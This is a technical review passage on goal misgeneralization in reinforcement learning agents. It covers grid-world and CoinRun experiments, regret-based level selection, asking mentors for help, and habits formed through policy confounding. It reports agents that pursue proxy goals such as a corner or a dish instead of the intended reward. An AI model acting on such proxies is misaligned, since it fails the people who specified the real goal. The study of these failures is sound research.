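At α = 0.001, about one batch in four contained a distinguishing level. At α = 0.01, an agent in the corner world could train on more than 15,000 levels in which going to the corner was wrong and still go to the corner in the test.

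Lack of skill does not explain the agents' low scores, because they earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels at every α, except for agents in the keys world trained only on distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the test runs by the proxy, and these scores were high where the intended scores were low. For the keys world, they used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying, since a mouse with three chests to open can't use more than three keys.

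These thresholds are rough, because most tested values of α are a factor of ten apart. In the corner world, the change could come anywhere between 1% and 10%. The results are averages over eight seeds in the corner world, three in the dish world and five with keys and chests, with error bars of one standard error. With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors on each side, compared with 2.4 for eight seeds. The averages also don't show whether all agents partly adopted the intended goal or some adopted it fully and others not at all.

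A further test suggests that a single agent can fall between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the agent from the first of the eight corner-world seeds in 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. As α rose, the agent reached the cheese in more of these positions, though it still missed it in some. The network from the original corner maze behaved similarly.

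### Training for longer

Training an agent for longer also gives it more experience of distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training in the dish world to 1,500 million steps, again with three seeds, and tested the agents every 100 million steps. At α = 0.001, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps, the point where the main experiment had ended. At lower values of α, further training helped less and less, and the agents still largely failed at the end.

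Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce the slack ε. A simpler explanation is that the number of distinguishing levels matters more than their share. In 1,500 million steps, an agent at α = 0.001 meets about 11,700 of them, close to the 15,600 that were enough at α = 0.01 in the main experiment. An agent at α = 0.0001 meets only about 1,170, fewer than the 1,560 that were too few at α = 0.001 in the main experiment. If this explanation is right, agents at α = 0.0001 should learn to seek the cheese after about 20 billion steps. If they still pursued the dish, the share itself would have to matter, perhaps because training on the many levels in between undoes what the agent learns from each distinguishing level.

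The number of distinguishing levels needed also depends on the proxy, since 15,600 were enough in the dish world but too few in the corner world.

### Cheese that strays a short way

In the main experiment, the cheese could be anywhere in a distinguishing level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried restricting it during training to square regions of different sizes around the top left corner, but still tested agents with the cheese anywhere. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels earned low returns for every region size.

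The grid-world condition is harder than the similar experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where the cheese moved within a region in every training level. In the grid world, the cheese left the corner only in the small share of distinguishing levels. Because the agents failed throughout, the experiment can't show how far the cheese must move from the corner when distinguishing levels are common enough to have an effect.

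### Six copies of the dish

Varying the number of dish channels directly tests salience. The extra channels are exact copies, so they make the dish easier to detect without adding information about where it is or how well it predicts reward.

When the dish and the cheese had one channel each, agents were somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. When the dish had more channels, agents became much more likely to pursue it.

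A simplified network shows why copies could have this effect. Suppose it scores each square by a weighted sum of its inputs, with one weight for the cheese channel and one for each of the six dish channels. In a non-distinguishing level, all seven channels mark the same square. An update that raises this square's score raises all seven weights by the same amount, so the total weight on the dish grows six times as fast as the weight on the cheese. When the two objects are in different places, the network then scores the dish's square higher. Only levels in which the objects are apart can correct this, and they have to overcome the dish's sixfold advantage. The agents' network has many layers, but its first layer combines the channels in a similar way.

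With a single dish channel, being "somewhat robust" at a tiny α could reflect the symmetry between the cheese and the dish rather than anything the agents learned from the rare distinguishing levels. If the two objects are always together and one channel marks each, training should not favour either. Some agents should then follow the cheese and others the dish, or an agent might go to whichever is nearer. On average, they would still reach the cheese fairly often.

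However, agents gave up the dish at a lower α than the corner, even though the dish had six channels and the corner had none of its own, so salience can't explain the difference between the worlds. This may be because the two proxies require different skills. An agent that goes to the dish has already learned to reach a marked square anywhere in the maze, and only has to respond to a different mark. An agent that goes to the corner always heads up and to the left, so to seek the cheese it must learn to read a position from its input and to navigate in directions it has never needed.

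The high threshold in keys and chests may have a different cause. A mouse that collects too many keys can still open chests if it has time, so it loses less return on each distinguishing level than a mouse that goes to the wrong object in the dish world. Theorem 1 depends only on the total loss of return, which stays small when distinguishing levels are rare and the loss on each is small.

### From the corner to the cheese

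*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares one author with the grid-world study, gives some support to the idea that the corner is easier to learn. The researchers removed the inner walls from the corner world, leaving an open 11-by-11 grid. They trained agents with a simpler method than PPO, without a critic, and followed how the agents' policies changed. The cheese was in a random place in 40% to 70% of levels, far above the 10% threshold, so the agents had plenty of evidence that the corner was not the goal.

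Many agents nonetheless passed through three stages:

1. They moved up or left at random, whatever the level looked like.
2. They took a direct route to the top left, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way.
3. They went straight to the cheese, wherever it was.

Each stage lasted a long time and gave way to the next fairly suddenly. In one run with cheese placed randomly in 60% of levels, stopping training early would have produced an agent that still headed for the corner. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 seeds for each of 12 combinations of α and discount factor. Every combination produced the first stage early in training, but some agents skipped the second. The follow-up on the corner maze had presented this order, corner first and cheese later, as an untested guess.

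Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. Their theory concerns an idealized learner that keeps a probability distribution over all settings of a network's weights and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, the learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

F = nG + λ log n

Here G is the policy's average regret, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. It is lower when more of the surrounding weight settings perform almost equally well. Early on, a simple policy can have the lower F despite its regret. As n grows, regret counts for more, and the learner switches to the better policy at the point n* where

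n* / log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

In the experiments, λ did rise as regret fell. Its average over 25 agents was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

The formula also suggests that the number of distinguishing levels the learner has met by the switch depends on α only through a logarithm. If pursuing the proxy loses an average return of r on each distinguishing level, the difference in G is αr, and that number is αn* = (difference in λ) · log n* / r. With a difference in λ of 200, similar to that between the last two stages, and r = 1, the switch comes after about 248,000 episodes at α = 0.01 and about 3 million at α = 0.001. The total rises twelvefold, but the number of distinguishing levels rises only from about 2,500 to 3,000. This agrees with longer training in the dish world, where the number of distinguishing levels seemed to matter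 more than their share. At α = 0, pursuing the proxy loses no return, so the switch never comes.

The exact figures should not be taken as predictions. Multiplying all rewards by ten would change n* in the formula, and Elliott and colleagues say that the relation between their idealized learner and gradient descent training is an open problem. They also did not test the small values of α at which agents in the grid worlds ended up with the proxy. Their experiments support the claim that agents learn the simpler policy first, but provide less evidence about when a rare distinguishing level is enough to displace it.

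### Why CoinRun agents needed so few

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare their thresholds with CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in 2% of levels prevented most of the failure. By the earlier estimate, at most about 0.8% of the CoinRun levels actually distinguished the goal from the proxy, while 1% was not enough in the corner world. The gap between the two environments is therefore larger than the 2% figure suggests.

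The gap may come partly from how the two teams measured success. Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent ran past the coin, which became much rarer at 2% but still happened. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a stricter standard, comparing average return with that of agents trained only on distinguishing levels.

The variety of distinguishing levels does not explain the gap. CoinRun agents trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, so 2% is only 2,000 distinguishing levels, which the agents could replay. In the corner world, agents at α = 0.01 saw several times as many different distinguishing levels, most of them only once.

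A more likely cause is the amount of experience that each distinguishing level supplies. In the grid worlds, every level gets 128 steps, so distinguishing levels make up a share α of the agent's experience. In CoinRun, agents stuck at the end wall could raise that share of experience to about 7%, as estimated earlier, which is close to the 10% that agents needed in the corner world. Experimenters could test this by ending CoinRun episodes when the agent reaches the wall. If the extra time matters, agents should need a larger share of levels with moved coins when episodes end this way.

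The difference in layout may also matter, because reaching a moved coin takes only a small detour, while moved cheese can require the mouse to go the opposite way from the start.

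## Finding distinguishing levels automatically, or asking for help

Agents that train on randomly drawn levels encounter distinguishing levels only by chance. The main method Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested instead uses an algorithm to select levels on which the agent has high regret. The algorithm has no information about the proxy or which levels are distinguishing. But an agent that pursues a proxy has high regret on levels where doing so loses reward, so the search should keep finding distinguishing levels until the agent stops pursuing the proxy.

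### Minimax regret

Ordinary training optimizes a policy for average return on a fixed mix of levels. In minimax regret training, an algorithm called the adversary chooses the mix to maximize the agent's expected regret, while the agent is trained to minimize it. If an agent in the corridor always goes right, the adversary can put the coin in cell 4, one step to the left of the start, where the agent's regret is 0.99. Once the agent has learned to turn left for that coin, its regret there is zero, and the adversary has to use other levels to increase the agent's regret.

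Let G(π; Λ) be the expected regret of policy π on levels drawn from a distribution Λ. Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns policies whose worst-case regret, the maximum of G(π; Λ) over every possible Λ, is within ε of the lowest that any policy can reach. For every such policy, and every new setting made up of levels that the adversary could have chosen,

V^R(π; new setting) ≥ max V^R(π′; new setting) − ε

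In the proof, the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the new setting.

Under Theorem 1 with ε = 0.01, an agent trained on 1% distinguishing levels could lose more than 0.9 in a new setting. For the same ε, Theorem 2 limits the loss to 0.01, however rare those levels are in the original mix. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix must be one of these minimax policies.

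The guarantee weakens if the adversary's levels can fall short of the worst case by η, because the possible loss then rises to ε + η. It also weakens if two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions, because no policy is optimal in both and some regret is unavoidable. The adversary can keep choosing such levels, and the agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret on other levels below the unavoidable amount.

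### Two ways to search for levels

The theorem doesn't explain how to find the worst levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing algorithms that search for them. The first, a version of prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of round:

1. In about two rounds out of three, it draws new levels from the ordinary training mix, runs the agent on them and estimates its regret. The agent does not learn from these runs. Levels with high regret replace levels with low regret in the buffer.
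2. In the other rounds, it picks levels from the buffer, favouring high regret, trains the agent on them with PPO, and updates the estimates.

PLR can repeat a distinguishing level only after it has drawn one. The second algorithm, ACCEL, adds a step after each training round. It copies the levels it has just used, makes 12 small random edits to each copy, and keeps the copies on which the agent has high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove a wall or move an object such as the mouse's starting point. They could turn one distinguishing level into many, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

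Both algorithms need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return on a level. The *max-latest* estimator uses the highest return the agent has ever earned on that level, minus its current average there. The *oracle-latest* estimator replaces that highest return with the true best return, which a separate program calculates. The program finds the shortest path in a maze with cheese, and compares 21,600 possible collection orders for keys and chests. Designers could rarely calculate the true best return in a realistic task, so the oracle serves to show what a better estimator would achieve.

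### Results in the grid worlds

In the corner world, agents trained on random levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn to go to the cheese. With every combination of algorithm and estimator, agents learned this at 1%, and with some combinations at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle estimator was the most robust, working in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. PLR with the max-latest estimator was the least robust overall.

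At the lowest share of distinguishing levels, ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 of them in an entire cheese-world run. In the corner world, by comparison, 15,600 were too few for an agent that encountered them at random. This suggests that the number of distinguishing levels in the original mix matters much less than how often the agent trains on them and their variants.

Selection takes more computation because the algorithm has to run the agent on levels it may never use for training. In the cheese worlds, a run took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for random levels. Using the extra time to train on more random levels would not have worked as well. In the dish world at the lowest shares, agents trained on random levels for 1,500 million steps still did worse than most regret-trained agents did after 200 million.

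Regret-based selection also reduced the effect of salience. The extra dish channels, which had a strong effect under random training, made little difference to the regret-trained agents, and the adversary chose distinguishing levels about as often regardless of the number of channels. The inductive bias towards the dish was presumably still there, but the agents had far more evidence against it. However, when Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, some regret-trained agents failed to collect it in certain positions.

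With no distinguishing levels in the training mix, success depended on what the edits could do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four rules:

| What the edits do to a level's type | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep it (main experiments) | Robust at low shares, but fails at α = 0 |
| Redraw it every time, making it distinguishing with probability α | Less robust |
| Redraw it about 65% of the time | In between |
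| Place the cheese at random, or make either keys or chests scarce at random | Robust even at α = 0 |

The last rule lets the adversary create distinguishing levels regardless of the training mix. This case is optimistic because the designers chose an edit that moves the cheese, which other designers might not have thought to include. Still, it is easier to allow the cheese to move than to know that agents will prefer the corner.

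### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than training on random levels. This was the only world where the max-latest adversaries did not choose distinguishing levels more often than chance.

The estimator detects a shortfall only if the agent has previously done better on the same level. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent spends so long collecting keys that it always opens only one chest. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2. But its best and average returns so far are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0. On an ordinary level with three keys and ten chests, the same agent might open three chests in half its runs and two in the rest. Its estimated regret there is 0.5, so the adversary selects the ordinary level. ACCEL then makes copies of that level, which may be why the same bias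 affected ACCEL more than PLR, even though ACCEL is the more flexible algorithm.

The problem is milder in the cheese worlds, where one accidental visit to the cheese reveals that the level can be solved. In the keys level, the agent would have to open three scarce chests in one run to reveal the full regret. ACCEL also succeeded in the keys world when it used the oracle, so the regret estimate caused the failure rather than minimax regret itself.

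Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Their new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, outperformed the others in their tests. They aimed to improve general skill, not to prevent goal misgeneralization.

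Other researchers have replaced regret with learnability, a score that favours levels the agent solves sometimes but not always. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, noting that exact regret is intractable in complex environments. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a viable alternative for driving, where rewards follow rare events such as collisions and regret estimates become noisy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. It may work poorly, because an agent that reliably goes to the dish never solves a level in which the cheese is somewhere else, so the score would rank that level as low as an impossible one.

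### Minimizing return instead of maximizing regret

A simpler adversary would choose the levels where the agent gets the lowest return, so it would not need to estimate the best possible return. It would choose levels where the cheese is away from the corner, because an agent that goes to the corner gets no reward there, but it would also choose levels that no agent can solve.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this approach, known as maximin, by changing the criterion PLR and ACCEL use to select levels. For most training mixes in the corner world, walls cut off the cheese in about 80% of the levels in the buffer, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels drawn at random. The agents got so little reward to learn from that they performed badly even when the cheese was in the corner. The regret-based algorithms quickly dropped unsolvable levels, because the best possible return on such a level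 is zero, and so the agent's regret is also zero.

Solvable levels can cause a similar problem. If the best possible return on some level is 0.2, no policy can have a worst-case return above 0.2, so earning more than that on other levels doesn't improve the worst case. A policy that earns 0.2 on that level could therefore pursue the proxy on any other level where doing so still earns at least 0.2.

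### Asking a mentor

Regret-based training requires a simulator or something similar in which the agent can practise on distinguishing levels. If no such level is available before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with PPO on levels with the coin at the end, and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on levels with randomly placed coins, using 1,000 seeds for each experiment. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

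Under the first set of rules, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain, for example when the probability of its most probable action fell below a threshold taken from its training levels. All five of these rules led to better performance than the agent achieved without help. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. This is what one would expect if the agent's goal is to go right. Such an agent has no reason to hesitate at a coin halfway through a level, but it has no familiar next step when it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end.

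Trinh and colleagues then trained an anomaly detector on observations from the training levels, and the agent asked for help when a new observation differed too much from these. The detector worked slightly better than the uncertainty rules when it was given the raw image, and clearly better when it was given the features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. Neither version beat an agent that asked at random with a fixed probability at each step. Random asking clearly outperformed the uncertainty rules at the same rate of requests, probably because it brought in the expert early in the level.

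To find out how much better a rule could be, they trained two controllers on the test levels to decide at each step which agent should act. Both did far better than any other method, and better than the expert alone. The controller that saw the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that saw only the first agent's features asked for help in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

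Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, no rule based on those features could detect that the coin has moved. This would support the earlier suspicion that CoinRun agents fail to register a coin away from the end wall. However, the evidence is indirect. The second controller may have learned about ledges because they were an easy cue that worked well enough, even if the features also contained some information about the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the features would be a more direct test.

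A larger successor suggests that the difficulty is not specific to this game. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a rate tuned in advance, was again among the strongest. They tuned each method on a simulated version of the problem, in which a deliberately undertrained agent could ask the fully trained one for help. Tuning on the real test instead made little difference in most environments, but allowing more complex rules for asking improved results substantially in 10 of the 19, which supports their view that the rules are too simple. However, their version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels instead of moving the coin, so it tests whether agents recognize their lack of skill more than whether they recognize an ambiguous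 goal.

Asking for help also leaves the agent's goal unchanged. In the experiments by Trinh and colleagues, the expert's actions did not update the network, so the agent would run past the next coin unless it asked again. For future work, they propose letting the agent learn from the expert's help.

### Asking which reward is right

Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), uses a different kind of help, a single answer from a human about what the goal is. They began with an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and recorded its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the original rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A human would see two images, one scoring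 highly under each candidate, and say which showed success. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the human's choice | 71.70% |

With 50,000 test levels per agent, chance variation in the levels can't explain these differences. But Armstrong and colleagues give only one score for each agent, so the variation between seeds is unknown. The final agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. There was no comparison agent trained on the true reward, so it is unclear how many of these misses came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

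The general approach is public. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains a classifier with several outputs that must all fit the labelled data but give different answers on unlabelled data. A few new labels then identify the best output. For N outputs, the number of randomly chosen labels that suffices to pick the best with probability 1 − δ is

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error between the best output and the next. With two outputs, 95% confidence and a gap of 0.5, this gives 36 labels. ACE needed only one answer because it chose images on which the candidates clearly differed. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, extend this line of work to cases where the misleading cue predicts the label perfectly in training, as the end of the level does in CoinRun.

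These methods can help only if the intended goal is among the candidates and a person can recognize it. In the yellow-line maze, a reward for lines in the green colour channel would have looked to a person like a reward for yellow lines. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that such methods are also highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. If the coins in all 50 exploratory levels had been near the end, ACE might have had little basis for separating the two rewards.

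A language model can take over part of the human's role. In the corner maze experiment by Nait El Barj and Sautory, GPT-4 read records of the agent's runs and identified the confusion between cheese and corner in 80% of queries. Its comparisons between runs, which supplied the new reward, were less reliable. GPT-4 picked the run shown second in 56% of pairs, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders.

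### If the reward is wrong on rare levels

Regret-based training assumes that the reward is correct on the levels it selects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong on such unusual levels. Selecting those levels could then amplify the error. Suppose a programming error in one corridor level out of 10,000 rewards the agent for entering cell 10 instead of for reaching the coin. Under random training, an agent that always fetches the coin loses at most 0.0001 reward on average, so it has almost no incentive to change. An adversary would find that the agent has high regret on the faulty level and train it there repeatedly.

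This matters little in games, where the same line of code rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it lies. It matters more where people have to judge each outcome, because they will have thought least about the rarest situations. In those settings, people could review the levels the adversary chooses. High regret means that either the agent or the reward is wrong, and a person could decide which before training continues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest treating the intended goal as uncertain on rare levels and looking for ways to make the agent behave safely despite this.

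Mentors and candidate rewards remove the need for a reward on new levels, but someone or something must still identify the right outcome. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, the mentor could do this because it had trained with the correct reward on levels where the coin had been moved.

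## Habits: when the agent's own behaviour creates the correlation

In the experiments so far, designers decided how often the goal and the proxy differed, for example by choosing where to put the coin. An agent can also create a misleading correlation itself. If it always takes the same route, details irrelevant to the task can become reliable signs of what to do next, and the network may learn to depend on them. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* (2023).

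### A maze with a signal at the start

Their main example, the Frozen T-Maze, has a green goal and a purple goal at its right-hand end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. Reaching the goal of that colour earns 1 point, reaching the other loses 1 point, and each step loses 0.1. Later observations show only the agent's location, but its network receives a stack of recent observations, so the signal is still available when the agent has to choose a goal.

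Early in training the agent wanders, and its location is unrelated to the signal. An agent that ignored the signal would pick the wrong goal half the time, so the network has to learn to use it. One of the best policies is to go up immediately after a green signal or down after a purple one, and follow that path to the end. An agent with this policy is on the upper path only if the signal was green, so its location is enough to identify the right goal. The network can then ignore the signal after the first step without losing any reward.

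For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one path to the other. The agent could take either path in training. On average over ten runs, PPO agents that had solved the maze without ice could no longer choose the correct goal.

To check the cause, the researchers changed only the signal in the stack, from green to purple, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right of the maze, near the goals. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. The network had learned to use the signal near the goals and then lost that ability. Longer training did harm here, although it helped agents in the open cheese world of Elliott and colleagues.

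### The definition

Let Φ(s) be the part of the state *s* that the network uses, such as the location without the signal. Φ is confounded by a policy π if, for some state and action *a*,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward when the agent has reached Φ(s) by following π. The "do" on the right means setting Φ(s) by intervention, which brings in states that π never visits. In the maze, an agent that follows its usual policy to the green goal always earns 1 point. An agent placed there by hand earns or loses a point, depending on the signal.

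The correlation between the signal and the agent's path grows as the agent takes the matching path more reliably. Suppose the two signals are equally common, and the agent takes the path that matches the signal with probability *p* and stays on it. An agent that ignores the signal after the first step then loses reward only in a fraction 1 − *p* of episodes, which is half of them at *p* = 0.5 and one in a hundred at *p* = 0.99. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the share of episodes that distinguish the goal from the proxy before training, but here that share depends on the policy and falls as the policy settles.

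### Stored experience and random actions

Suau and colleagues compared PPO, which trains only on fresh experience, with DQN, which learns the value of each action and trains on a store of past experience called a replay buffer. They used ten seeds and added two environments. In Key2Door, the agent must fetch a key near the start of a corridor and then open the door at the far end. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent learns a route along the top row and is then forced onto the bottom row.

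In all three environments, PPO's test return rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN performed optimally in the ordinary and altered versions long after it had found the best policy. But this depended on the size of the buffer and the amount of randomness:

| Training method | Frozen T-Maze | Diversion | Key2Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, last 100,000 steps stored | Robust | Robust | Robust |
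| DQN, last 10,000 steps stored | Gets worse | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| DQN, 10,000 stored, 10% random actions throughout | Robust | Improved | No improvement |
| PPO, 20% of actions replaced at random | Robust | Improved | No improvement |

DQN's random exploration normally fell to zero over the first 20,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 has lost all of that early experience by step 30,000, while a buffer of 100,000 discards nothing until step 100,000. The larger buffer may only postpone the problem in longer runs.

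Random actions probably failed in Key2Door because one wrong step there changes little. An agent has to make several wrong moves to arrive at the door without the key. If it starts one cell from the key and four cells from the end of the corridor, and steps toward the key 90% of the time, it reaches the end without the key in only about 1 episode in 7,400. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, a single step can move the agent to the other path. The amount of randomness therefore matters less than whether it produces the situations in which the shortcut fails.

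### How the advantage function weakens a habit

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a standard part of many algorithms can counteract policy confounding. Methods such as PPO weight each update by some measure of how well the action turned out. One option is the Q-value, Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the average value of the situation as the network represents it:

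A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Suau proves that this equals

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the probability of this state and action among all those that the network represents identically, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. The more routine a combination is, the smaller the first factor, and so the smaller the update.

Suau works this out for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Suppose the network uses only the location, and the agent is at location 6, next to the door. The Q-value of moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it, but the advantages change as the policy improves:

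| Probability of the best action | Share of visits without the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With raw Q-values, every success at the door strengthens "move right at location 6" with a weight of 1, while a failure has a weight of 0 and so does not correct the habit. With advantages, a rare failure has nearly full weight and a routine success has almost none.

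Averaged over unlimited experience, Q-values and advantages give the same update. In practice they differ because batches are small, 32 steps in these experiments, and many contain no visit to the door without the key. Such a batch still reinforces the habit when the update uses Q-values, but barely reinforces it when the update uses advantages. Using advantages doesn't add the missing visits, so its main effect is probably to preserve what the network learned when those visits were still common.

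Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, on the same three environments with ten seeds each. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and altered versions, but agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

In the earlier study, PPO failed even though it uses advantages by default. Suau hypothesizes that this happened because most PPO implementations normalize the advantages in each batch, which can turn a routine advantage of 0.006 back into a large update. In Key2Door, agents trained with normalization did fail the test. Normalization, a common default, may therefore influence whether an agent forms a habit.

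The scaling may not be the whole explanation. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages also kept using several different routes, while the Q-value agents settled on one per signal. Varied routes would keep the signal necessary whatever the size of the updates. Training both kinds of agent on the same recorded mixture of routes could separate the two causes. Suau draws no conclusions about larger environments, since the three environments tested were built to show the problem and each run took less than five minutes on a laptop.

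### Exploration as a separate factor

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect with background colour. The agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to reach the centre. In training, each starting point has its own background colour, so colour perfectly predicts the right move on the direct routes. Over 100 seeds, PPO agents solved these levels but failed with a new colour. An agent that moves between the ends before heading for the centre sees every end with every colour, which removes the correlation. Agents that began each training episode by exploring generalized to the new colour.

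In a larger maze of four rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues compared this method with one that explored throughout training. The agent that kept exploring covered more of the environment but generalized worse. They attribute this to inaccurate value estimates in states that the agent visited but seldom learned to solve, which can introduce new false correlations.

Exploration also matters when there is no shortcut to learn. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) compares two agents on a 5-by-5 grid. Each stored a separate value for every cell and action, so there was no network that could ignore a variable. One explored by occasionally acting at random, and the other by favouring actions it had rarely tried. Both learned the route from the training start, but over 100 runs only the second reliably found the best route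 from a new start, because the first knew too little about the cells off its usual route.

The same ambiguity affects the evidence from simulated robots. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to move robots and then started each one in the middle of another agent's successful run. On a humanoid robot, PPO agents normally failed 3.9% of the time, but failed from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. For soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards agents for varying their actions, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38.0%. Restarting SAC agents from their own earlier states during training cut the 38.0% failure rate to 5.8%.

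Suau and colleagues count this as a simple form of policy confounding, because each agent runs in its own posture and can rely on features of that posture. But a robot that falls over in an unfamiliar posture may just lack the skill to recover. The results show that the algorithm and the range of starting states affect generalization, but they are weaker evidence that the agents learned shortcuts.

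### Habits and proxy goals

A habit is a shortcut for choosing actions and, unlike a proxy goal, isn't necessarily something the agent pursues. Agents playing the video game Pong show that a shortcut doesn't require a different goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which the game programs to follow the ball. The agents still return the ball and win, but they performed worse when the researchers froze the opponent's paddle as the ball approached the agent. They are better described as using a poor source of information than as wanting to follow a paddle. This is not policy confounding, because the game creates the correlation rather than the agent's own behaviour.

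The distinction is harder to draw in the Frozen T-Maze, because an agent that sees green, slips to the lower path and walks to the purple goal looks just like an agent whose objective is to reach the purple goal. Its behaviour would also meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

Pushing the agent a second time, back onto the upper path, could show whether it has adopted the purple goal or only a habit. An agent with the purple goal should return to the lower path, whereas one with only a habit should now go to the green goal. One could still describe the second agent's goal as "the end of whichever path I am on", but that only restates the habit. The CoinRun actor that kept moving right through a permeable wall is similar, because no particular destination explained its behaviour.

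Looking inside the network doesn't always settle the question either. Blüml and colleagues note that maps of which pixels matter to a Pong agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent tracks the ball, but its shortcut showed up only when the game was changed.

### A share that shrinks during training

Two agents can train on identical levels and still get different amounts of evidence against a shortcut, because their algorithms lead them to different states. What they learn therefore depends on how often each agent reaches states where the shortcut fails and how long its algorithm keeps that experience, as well as on the share of levels that distinguish the shortcut from the intended goal.

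These states tend to become rarer as the policy becomes more deterministic, and can do so faster than the randomness of single actions suggests. An agent that takes its usual action 90% of the time follows its usual route exactly in about 12% of 20-step episodes. At 99%, it does so in 82%. *Long-MDR* (2026) makes the same point about language models doing long research tasks, where a modest fall in the randomness of actions can greatly reduce the variety of whole trajectories.

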